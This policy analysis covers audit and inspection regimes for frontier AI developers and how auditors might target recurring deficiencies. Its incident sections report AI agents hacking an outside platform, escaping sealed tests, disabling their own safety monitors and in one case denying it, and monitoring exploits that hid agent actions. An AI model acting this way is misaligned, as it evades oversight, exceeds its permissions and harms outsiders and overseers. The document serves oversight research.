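# Adapting audit and inspection plans for frontier AI developers to observed deficiency trends

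## Who audits frontier AI developers, and what counts as a deficiency

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best-known examples. Several governments now require these companies to publish how they guard against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and in 2026 lawmakers began to require outside checks as well. No outsider can check everything, because a developer may have several models in training or in use at once, changes them often, and keeps much of its safety work internal. An auditor with a small team and a few months therefore has to choose what to examine. Adapting an audit plan to deficiency trends means using the problems found in earlier audits to decide what to examine in the next year's audit.

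### The terms

An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims, controls or compliance against stated criteria. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a limit on which employees can copy a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) or a review that managers must hold before a release. An inspection covers similar ground, but a public authority or a body that oversees auditors carries it out, and the inspector has the power to demand access. Auditors more often work under contract with the company they examine.

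A model evaluation tests the model rather than the company. Evaluators might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An auditor instead checks whether the developer ran the test before release, as it had promised, and whether a high score changed anyone's decision.

A deficiency is a shortfall against a law, a standard or the developer's own commitment, found by an audit or inspection. An incident is an event, such as the four kinds of "critical safety incident" listed in a pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026): unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Either a deficiency or an incident can occur alone. If a thief takes the weights through a previously unknown software flaw while every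 control ran as specified, the developer has had an incident but perhaps no deficiency. If a developer skips a required risk assessment and then releases a model that harms nobody, an auditor should record a deficiency even without an incident.

How drafters define both terms affects what an audit planner sees. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill in Congress, came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A regulator who planned audits from reports under the bill's definition might never receive a report about the event that prompted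 it.

Deficiencies are hard to define because they depend on the standard used. Under Illinois law, auditors look for deviations from the statute, which requires a developer to comply with its own published safety framework. The FRONTIER Act also refers to a deficiency in achieving "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could meet every commitment in its framework and still not meet that standard. When deficiencies are measured against a developer's own framework, a developer that commits to little has few ways to fall short. Nine deficiencies at one developer and three at another may therefore reflect how the two wrote their frameworks more than how safely they work.

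Auditors can plan by fixed rotation or by risk. Suppose a developer has twelve auditable units, meaning parts that an auditor can examine on their own, such as incident response or capability testing. Under fixed rotation, the auditor examines four units a year in a set order and returns to each every third year, regardless of what the audits find. Under risk-based planning, the auditor ranks the units by how likely a serious shortfall is and how much harm it could do, then spends more days on the higher-ranked units. If this year's audit finds that staff twice bypassed the release review, the auditor examines release reviews again next year. The drawback is that some low-ranked units go unexamined for longer, and in that time the auditor can't check whether the low ranking was correct.

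### Illinois

Illinois has the only US law that requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The duty applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

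Each such developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, a term from financial auditing, where the standards are long and detailed. For AI, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names just one generally recognised risk management framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023 and companies follow voluntarily. Two Illinois auditors could therefore test the same control in different ways, and their results could not be combined to show a trend.

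The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. An auditor who is satisfied overall might therefore leave out smaller shortfalls. The law firm Cooley similarly reads the duty as one to identify "material deviations". This makes the reports less useful for planning, because trends often consist of small, repeated shortfalls.

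Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, so later auditors should be able to consult it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the same two offices within 72 hours, and send the emergency agency summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, through civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to commission the audit counts as a violation. For the smallest company in scope, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is trivial, so publication probably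 influences developers more than the fine does.

### California and New York

California and New York both require developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but neither requires an audit. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California and 100 in New York. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes California's bar for a reportable incident as high. A high bar gives audit planners few reports, mostly about disasters. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to a wider range of loss-of-control events.

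In the same month, California adopted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to be audited. A company sued over harm from its model may cite an audit it commissioned, which the law treats as relevant to the case but not decisive. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). SB 813 also creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organization. Governor Newsom has ordered the state to publish the criteria for that grade by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

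AB 1405 is in one respect the better law for spotting trends. Every report under it must give the audit's scope, its limitations, and the remedies for each deficiency the auditor identified, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The scope and limitations show how much the auditor examined, which readers need to know to interpret a count of deficiencies, since five failures among ten controls is a much higher rate than five among two hundred.

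Mandatory audits may follow. In November, a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended them, along with state licences for auditors and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports. The panel also asked the state to consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation, rather than letting developers choose, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators cannot introduce bills to enact these proposals until they return on 7 December. Virginia is at an earlier stage, with a 2026 law directing a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors.

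### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The only federal arrangement in force is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checking. The company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team makes sure they work, an external auditor assesses them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

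After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. So the first external auditors with a general brief to check safety controls at these six companies may start work a year before Illinois requires any. No statute would require their audits at that point, and the Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses the dates.

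Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside check, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier, who would judge whether the safeguards are good enough and could see unredacted records at any time. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day.

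The bill also takes away a verifier's licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record problems. It may also give them a reason to record every doubt, and a planner would then have to separate serious findings from those recorded only as protection.

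As of early December, the bill has not advanced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it first, the bill lapses in early January, when Democrats take control of both. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing. Trahan's office names the Illinois Act among its targets, so Congress could remove the first statutory audit requirement before anyone performs an audit under it. Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws, but no new bill text has followed.

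### The European Union

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, has the strongest powers. These took effect on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence of steps. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientific experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and require access, including to source code. It can then order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

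This is inspection in the terms set out above, with model evaluation as one of its instruments. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks as a "first tool of choice". It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Limited staff may be part of the reason, since Christoph describes the responsible unit as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. However, the Commission describes no published record of what the dialogues find, so a pattern across developers would probably be visible only to the AI Office.

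### Who can redirect a later audit

In practice, a regime supports adaptive planning if someone who has read one year's findings can require the next examination to cover a particular control or unit. Most of these regimes give no one that power.

| Regime | Who settles the scope | Power to redirect a later examination |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The Act fixes the subject; the auditor and the developer settle the detail | None stated; the state can issue guidance and can sue |
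| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer and the auditor it hires | None |
| White House Accord | The company and its auditor | None outside the company; the board committee could do it |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Yes, through document requests and model evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The auditor, and for the largest developers the licensed verifier | None in the official summary, but the verifier has access at any time |

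The clearest power of this kind appeared in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026. Congress never took it up in that form, but the FRONTIER Act later came from it. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) explains that the draft provided for audits twice a year, and for additional ones whenever the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested them. A director who noticed the same weakness at two developers could have sent auditors to look for it at a third.

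The European Commission can choose when to use its oversight power, and earlier findings are only one factor in that choice. Under its guidelines, developers that have not signed its code of practice can expect more information requests than those that have, regardless of earlier findings.

In Illinois, whether audits adapt to past deficiencies will depend on the auditor. Nothing in the published summaries of the Act stops an auditor from reading the previous year's report and focusing on the weakest controls, and state guidance could encourage this. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in the autumn that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor who returns to a client's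 weakest controls every year has to resist that pressure, and has no statutory instruction to cite for doing so.

Nobody has yet completed a statutory audit cycle at a frontier developer. The Illinois audit duty is the earliest in force in the United States, and its first audits begin in 2028. Auditors there won't have a previous statutory report to plan from until 2029.

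## What reviews and incidents have shown so far

Without statutory reports, an auditor drawing up a plan today has to rely on outside researchers' reviews of a few controls and risk assessments, incidents disclosed by developers, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a nonprofit's grades for nine developers. Most of the detail concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. METR did most of the reviews, so the record partly reflects what one small organisation chose to examine and could get access to.

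### Outside tests of monitoring

The nearest thing so far to an audit of a single control is a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, carried out at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human involvement) for misbehaviour. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

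The researchers found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. They did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. An outside planner therefore can't tell how large the gaps were.

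OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October, so the only evidence of remediation is OpenAI's statement. The system had also changed, because the researchers assessed it as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Two people can show in three weeks that gaps exist, but not how many remain. A second test would help, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another monitoring assessment by METR.

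A METR researcher had already done similar work from inside Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in June that the researcher had also found, with modest effort, weaknesses in the monitoring, but METR thought current models would find them very hard to exploit.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that its models pose no more than a stated level of some risk. A reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports the argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, covers what these reports contain, how Anthropic selects outside reviewers, and what access those reviewers get.

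In October 2025, METR published its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and examined the claim that the risk of two Claude models taking harmful actions on their own was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare the full text with what the public would read.

The next review, in March 2026, covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read unredacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report from 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly and suggested further analysis in some places.

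The review of May 2026 was the least favourable. Anthropic had argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so its conclusion is not evidence that the risk is high. For an auditor, the inadequate support is still close to a deficiency, because a developer that relies on written risk assessments needs them to be well supported.

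The same reviewer conducted all three of these reviews of Anthropic over about six months, which makes them the closest thing to a series that exists for any frontier developer. But the first two concerned sabotage and the third concerned automated research, so one adverse result doesn't show that Anthropic's risk reports were getting worse.

The series may also have a gap. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers events up to 15 July. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter, on chemical and biological weapons.

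METR returned to the subject of automated research. From mid-August to late October, it used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own development. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company began the work with METR because it expected progress to keep accelerating. So although the study looks like a reviewer following up on a weak area, that was not the reason he gave.

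METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Planners need more exercises like this to learn whether a weakness is common across the industry, because separate reviews of individual companies differ in subject and access as well as in what they find.

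### Incidents disclosed in 2026

The best-known incident is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, the day the monitoring pilot began.

METR and Redwood also investigated this breach. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Had they kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. They also said that,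 when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and a framework for reporting others. The framework prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported that any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI cautioned that the cases were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

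By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The latest four all dated from June, and OpenAI had discovered three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by *Fortune*. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs earlier that month. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reported that one of them had then denied doing so.

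California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents and had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that an agent left its test environment on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that account is right, the response failed even though detection worked, so an auditor would want to examine the two separately.

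No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's point about other labs. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is investigating those incidents too.

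### The AI Safety Index

Reviews and incident reports leave out most developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

All nine developers received their lowest or joint-lowest grade in existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The best grade there was a D+. The whole industry may be weakest in this area, or the graders may have set a harder standard for it. A planner can't tell which from the grades, and the area has just four indicators.

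Ten of the 37 indicators behind the grades concern information sharing, so what a company publishes can raise or lower its score. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Audits against these developers' own frameworks could therefore record fewer deficiencies even if safety has not improved.

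### The evidence side by side

| Source | Developer | Area examined | Finding | Not seen or not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot, in The Straits Times | OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | Several gaps; OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting production | Whether the fixes work; the system after 21 July |
| METR, test from inside the company | Anthropic | Monitoring of internal agents | Weaknesses, very hard for current models to exploit | Other controls |
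| METR, review of March 2026 | Anthropic | Argument about sabotage risk | Evidence generally clear; more analysis needed in places | Public readers see a redacted report |
| METR, review of May 2026 | Anthropic | Argument about automated research | Report does not adequately support its conclusion | How high the risk actually is |
| METR's November report, in Scripps News | Anthropic | Speed of AI development | About twice as fast as a year earlier | Much of the key evidence, which Anthropic redacted |
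| Hugging Face investigation, in The Indian Express | OpenAI | Containment of agents | Agents set off a hack of an outside company | Non-public details, which OpenAI redacted |
| OpenAI's incident reports, in Financiarul | OpenAI | Unauthorised actions by agents | 19 cases by mid-October | Unpublished cases; how often such behaviour occurs |
| California's complaint, in IBTimes UK | OpenAI | Loss of control during testing | More than 80 cases alleged, 27 of them public | Untested in court |
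| Anthropic's disclosures, in Tom's Guide | Anthropic | Containment of agents | Models left sealed tests and entered outside systems | METR's investigation is unfinished |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine developers | Six areas of safety practice | Best overall grade C+; existential safety weakest | How safely models perform in production |

### Whether the problems cluster

Most of the adverse findings concern containment of agents, monitoring, or disclosure. The case for a real cluster is strongest for containment, because some of those findings came from victims and so don't depend on where an auditor decided to look. Hugging Face published its account of the breach five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.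 However, relying on victims' reports favours failures that affect outsiders. A company has strong reason to investigate when an agent breaks into its servers, but outsiders are unlikely to notice if a manager at the developer skips a release review or too many employees can copy a model's weights.

The evidence on monitoring is harder to interpret. METR's researchers found weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but because they had set out to test monitoring, they were unlikely to find problems elsewhere. Their results show that monitoring was imperfect at both companies, not that it was worse than security or release decisions, which nobody tested in the same way. The two October cases at OpenAI add to this evidence because they arose during ordinary coding work rather than in a test.

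Almost all the evidence about disclosure concerns OpenAI. California's investigators could compare what the company had told them with what it had told the public, and by their figures about a third of the incidents were public. No one has published such a comparison for another developer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI discloses a larger or smaller share of its incidents than its competitors do.

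Even the published incidents make a poor sample for finding clusters, because OpenAI gives priority to what is new and clusters consist largely of repeats. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that the company had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI later explained that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Giving priority to new behaviour is sensible for informing other researchers, who learn little from a tenth example of a known problem, but an auditor can see from that example that the developer has not fixed the problem.

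Incident dates can also be misleading. OpenAI found several June incidents only in August or September, so a planner looking at the list in October would see many cases in early summer and few afterwards. The decline might be because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards after July, or because it had not yet finished searching its records for the later months. The planner could distinguish between these explanations only by counting again after that search was finished.

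Most of these events are also incidents rather than deficiencies. To use them in a plan, an auditor has to work out which control should have prevented each one and whether the developer had committed to operating it. Public reports seldom include this information.

This evidence seems to justify extra auditor-days for containment and monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be a mistake to take those days from other areas because they have produced no findings, since outsiders have barely examined them. The same applies to other companies. None of the inside reviews described here took place at xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, so the lack of findings there provides almost no information about their practices.

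### Who controls what outsiders can see

Developers have so far decided which outsiders may review them, what those reviewers may examine and, to a varying degree, what they may publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who studied evaluations of dangerous capabilities, found that external evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models. They also found no common framework for describing how much access an evaluator had, and proposed one. Without a common framework, readers can't easily compare a clean result from a week of restricted testing with one from three months inside the company.

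Anthropic set out its own scheme on 15 October 2026, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes its three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge these publicly. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

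Even at the third tier, METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An information barrier keeps METR researchers on other Anthropic projects from seeing the six evaluators' work, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported.

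These differences affect how much a planner can infer when an evaluator publishes no adverse findings. If METR examines a control under the third tier and publishes nothing adverse about it, that is some evidence that the control works. The absence of adverse findings from a first-tier evaluator is weaker evidence because Anthropic had to approve the report.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks do not choose their examiners. Anthropic named Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have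 no other significant business with the labs they assess.

Publication terms were in dispute only days before Anthropic's announcement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence in September. The labs said they worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, another source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

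The Indian Express reported that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It does reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The monitoring pilot ran on stricter terms than this usual practice. If terms differ between reviews, a rise in published findings about a company may only mean that its reviewers negotiated better terms.

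Giving a reviewer deep access does not guarantee that the public can check the result. For the November report on the speed of AI development, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument against full publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to a later auditor who is bound by confidentiality and needs to know what METR saw.

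OpenAI began its next round of reviews on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

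Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

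Apollo's terms also allow it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A list of these refusals would help the next auditor identify questions that employees raised and Apollo could not answer in its published report.

OpenAI has said that these first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Most of what outsiders learn about the company over the next year will therefore probably concern those subjects, even if its most serious deficiencies are elsewhere.

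## Recording findings and judging clusters in small samples

Existing reviews and incident reports rarely use the same categories. To tell whether a developer's incident response is getting worse, or whether two developers share a weakness, an auditor first has to record every finding in the same form so that the findings can be counted. The counts will be small.

### The record for each finding

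*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) offers a usable starting point by sorting audits into three levels. Model-level audits cover the model's behaviour and capabilities, including whether filters block harmful output. System-level audits cover the technology and teams around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and who can stop them.

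They also distinguish failures in a control's design from failures in its operation. A release review has a design failure if its rules let a product manager overrule the safety team, and an operating failure if the rules are sound but staff skipped the review in March.

Gomez and colleagues illustrate their approach with an invented finding, rated medium. A developer's incident logs kept too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what had happened, because the standard retention schedule had purged key data before the investigation began. The auditor recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Management's response is subject to legal review and due in the first quarter.

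That is enough for a manager to fix the problem, but not for next year's auditor to count it. The table shows the finding as a full record, with entries marked "assumed" added for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Developer A (assumed) |
| Auditable unit | Incident response |
| Level | System |
| Criterion breached | The developer's own framework, which promises a root-cause analysis of every serious incident (assumed) |
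| Severity | Medium |
| Design or operation | Design, because the purge ran on schedule |
| Root cause | Nobody checked the retention schedule against investigators' needs (assumed) |
| How detected | The auditor reread the files of past incidents (assumed) |
| Exposure | One of four controls tested in this unit, six auditor-days (assumed) |
| Remediation | Response due in the first quarter; the auditor has not checked a fix |

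Whether a finding is recorded as a failure of design or of operation affects how much testing the auditor needs. The retention schedule was a design failure. It worked as written and would purge the next incident's data too, so the auditor can establish the problem by examining it once. A failure of operation may be a single lapse or a habit, and the auditor has to sample many occasions to tell which.

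The remediation field should separate fixes the developer has reported from fixes the auditor has checked. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. These would be two records, each with a fix reported but unverified. The number of hidden actions belongs under severity because it measures how far one deficiency reached.

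*FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, found that existing reporting schemes vary substantially in what they accept and how they classify it. The tool is designed to accept flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, and to collect enough structured detail to tell them apart. An auditor could similarly keep incidents and deficiencies in one register, with a field that separates them.

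Findings can be sorted into categories later, but this leaves gaps. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) sorted 23,818 audit findings into about twenty categories by matching titles, then the surrounding text, and then using a language model for serious or leftover cases, but 7.9% still ended up under "Other". The researchers also had to label the causes of real attacks themselves, because their source for those attacks used different terms. Auditors of frontier developers can agree on categories before the first statutory audits. They should also keep the original wording of each finding so that a successor can reclassify it.

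*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends also recording the assumptions under which each finding holds, such as the model version. This takes little effort, and later auditors will need those assumptions to decide how much weight an old finding still deserves.

### Grading severity

Without a written definition of each grade, auditors will apply their own. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI tools that write up medical consultations, graded errors by their consequences. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting one makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral one has no plausible consequence.

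The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades its inspections by the response they call for. *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026) explains that the highest class means the agency views regulatory action as warranted. Such a grade could change with the agency's willingness or capacity to act. Grading findings by their consequences seems better for frontier developers, since few of the bodies that will read these audits can order any action.

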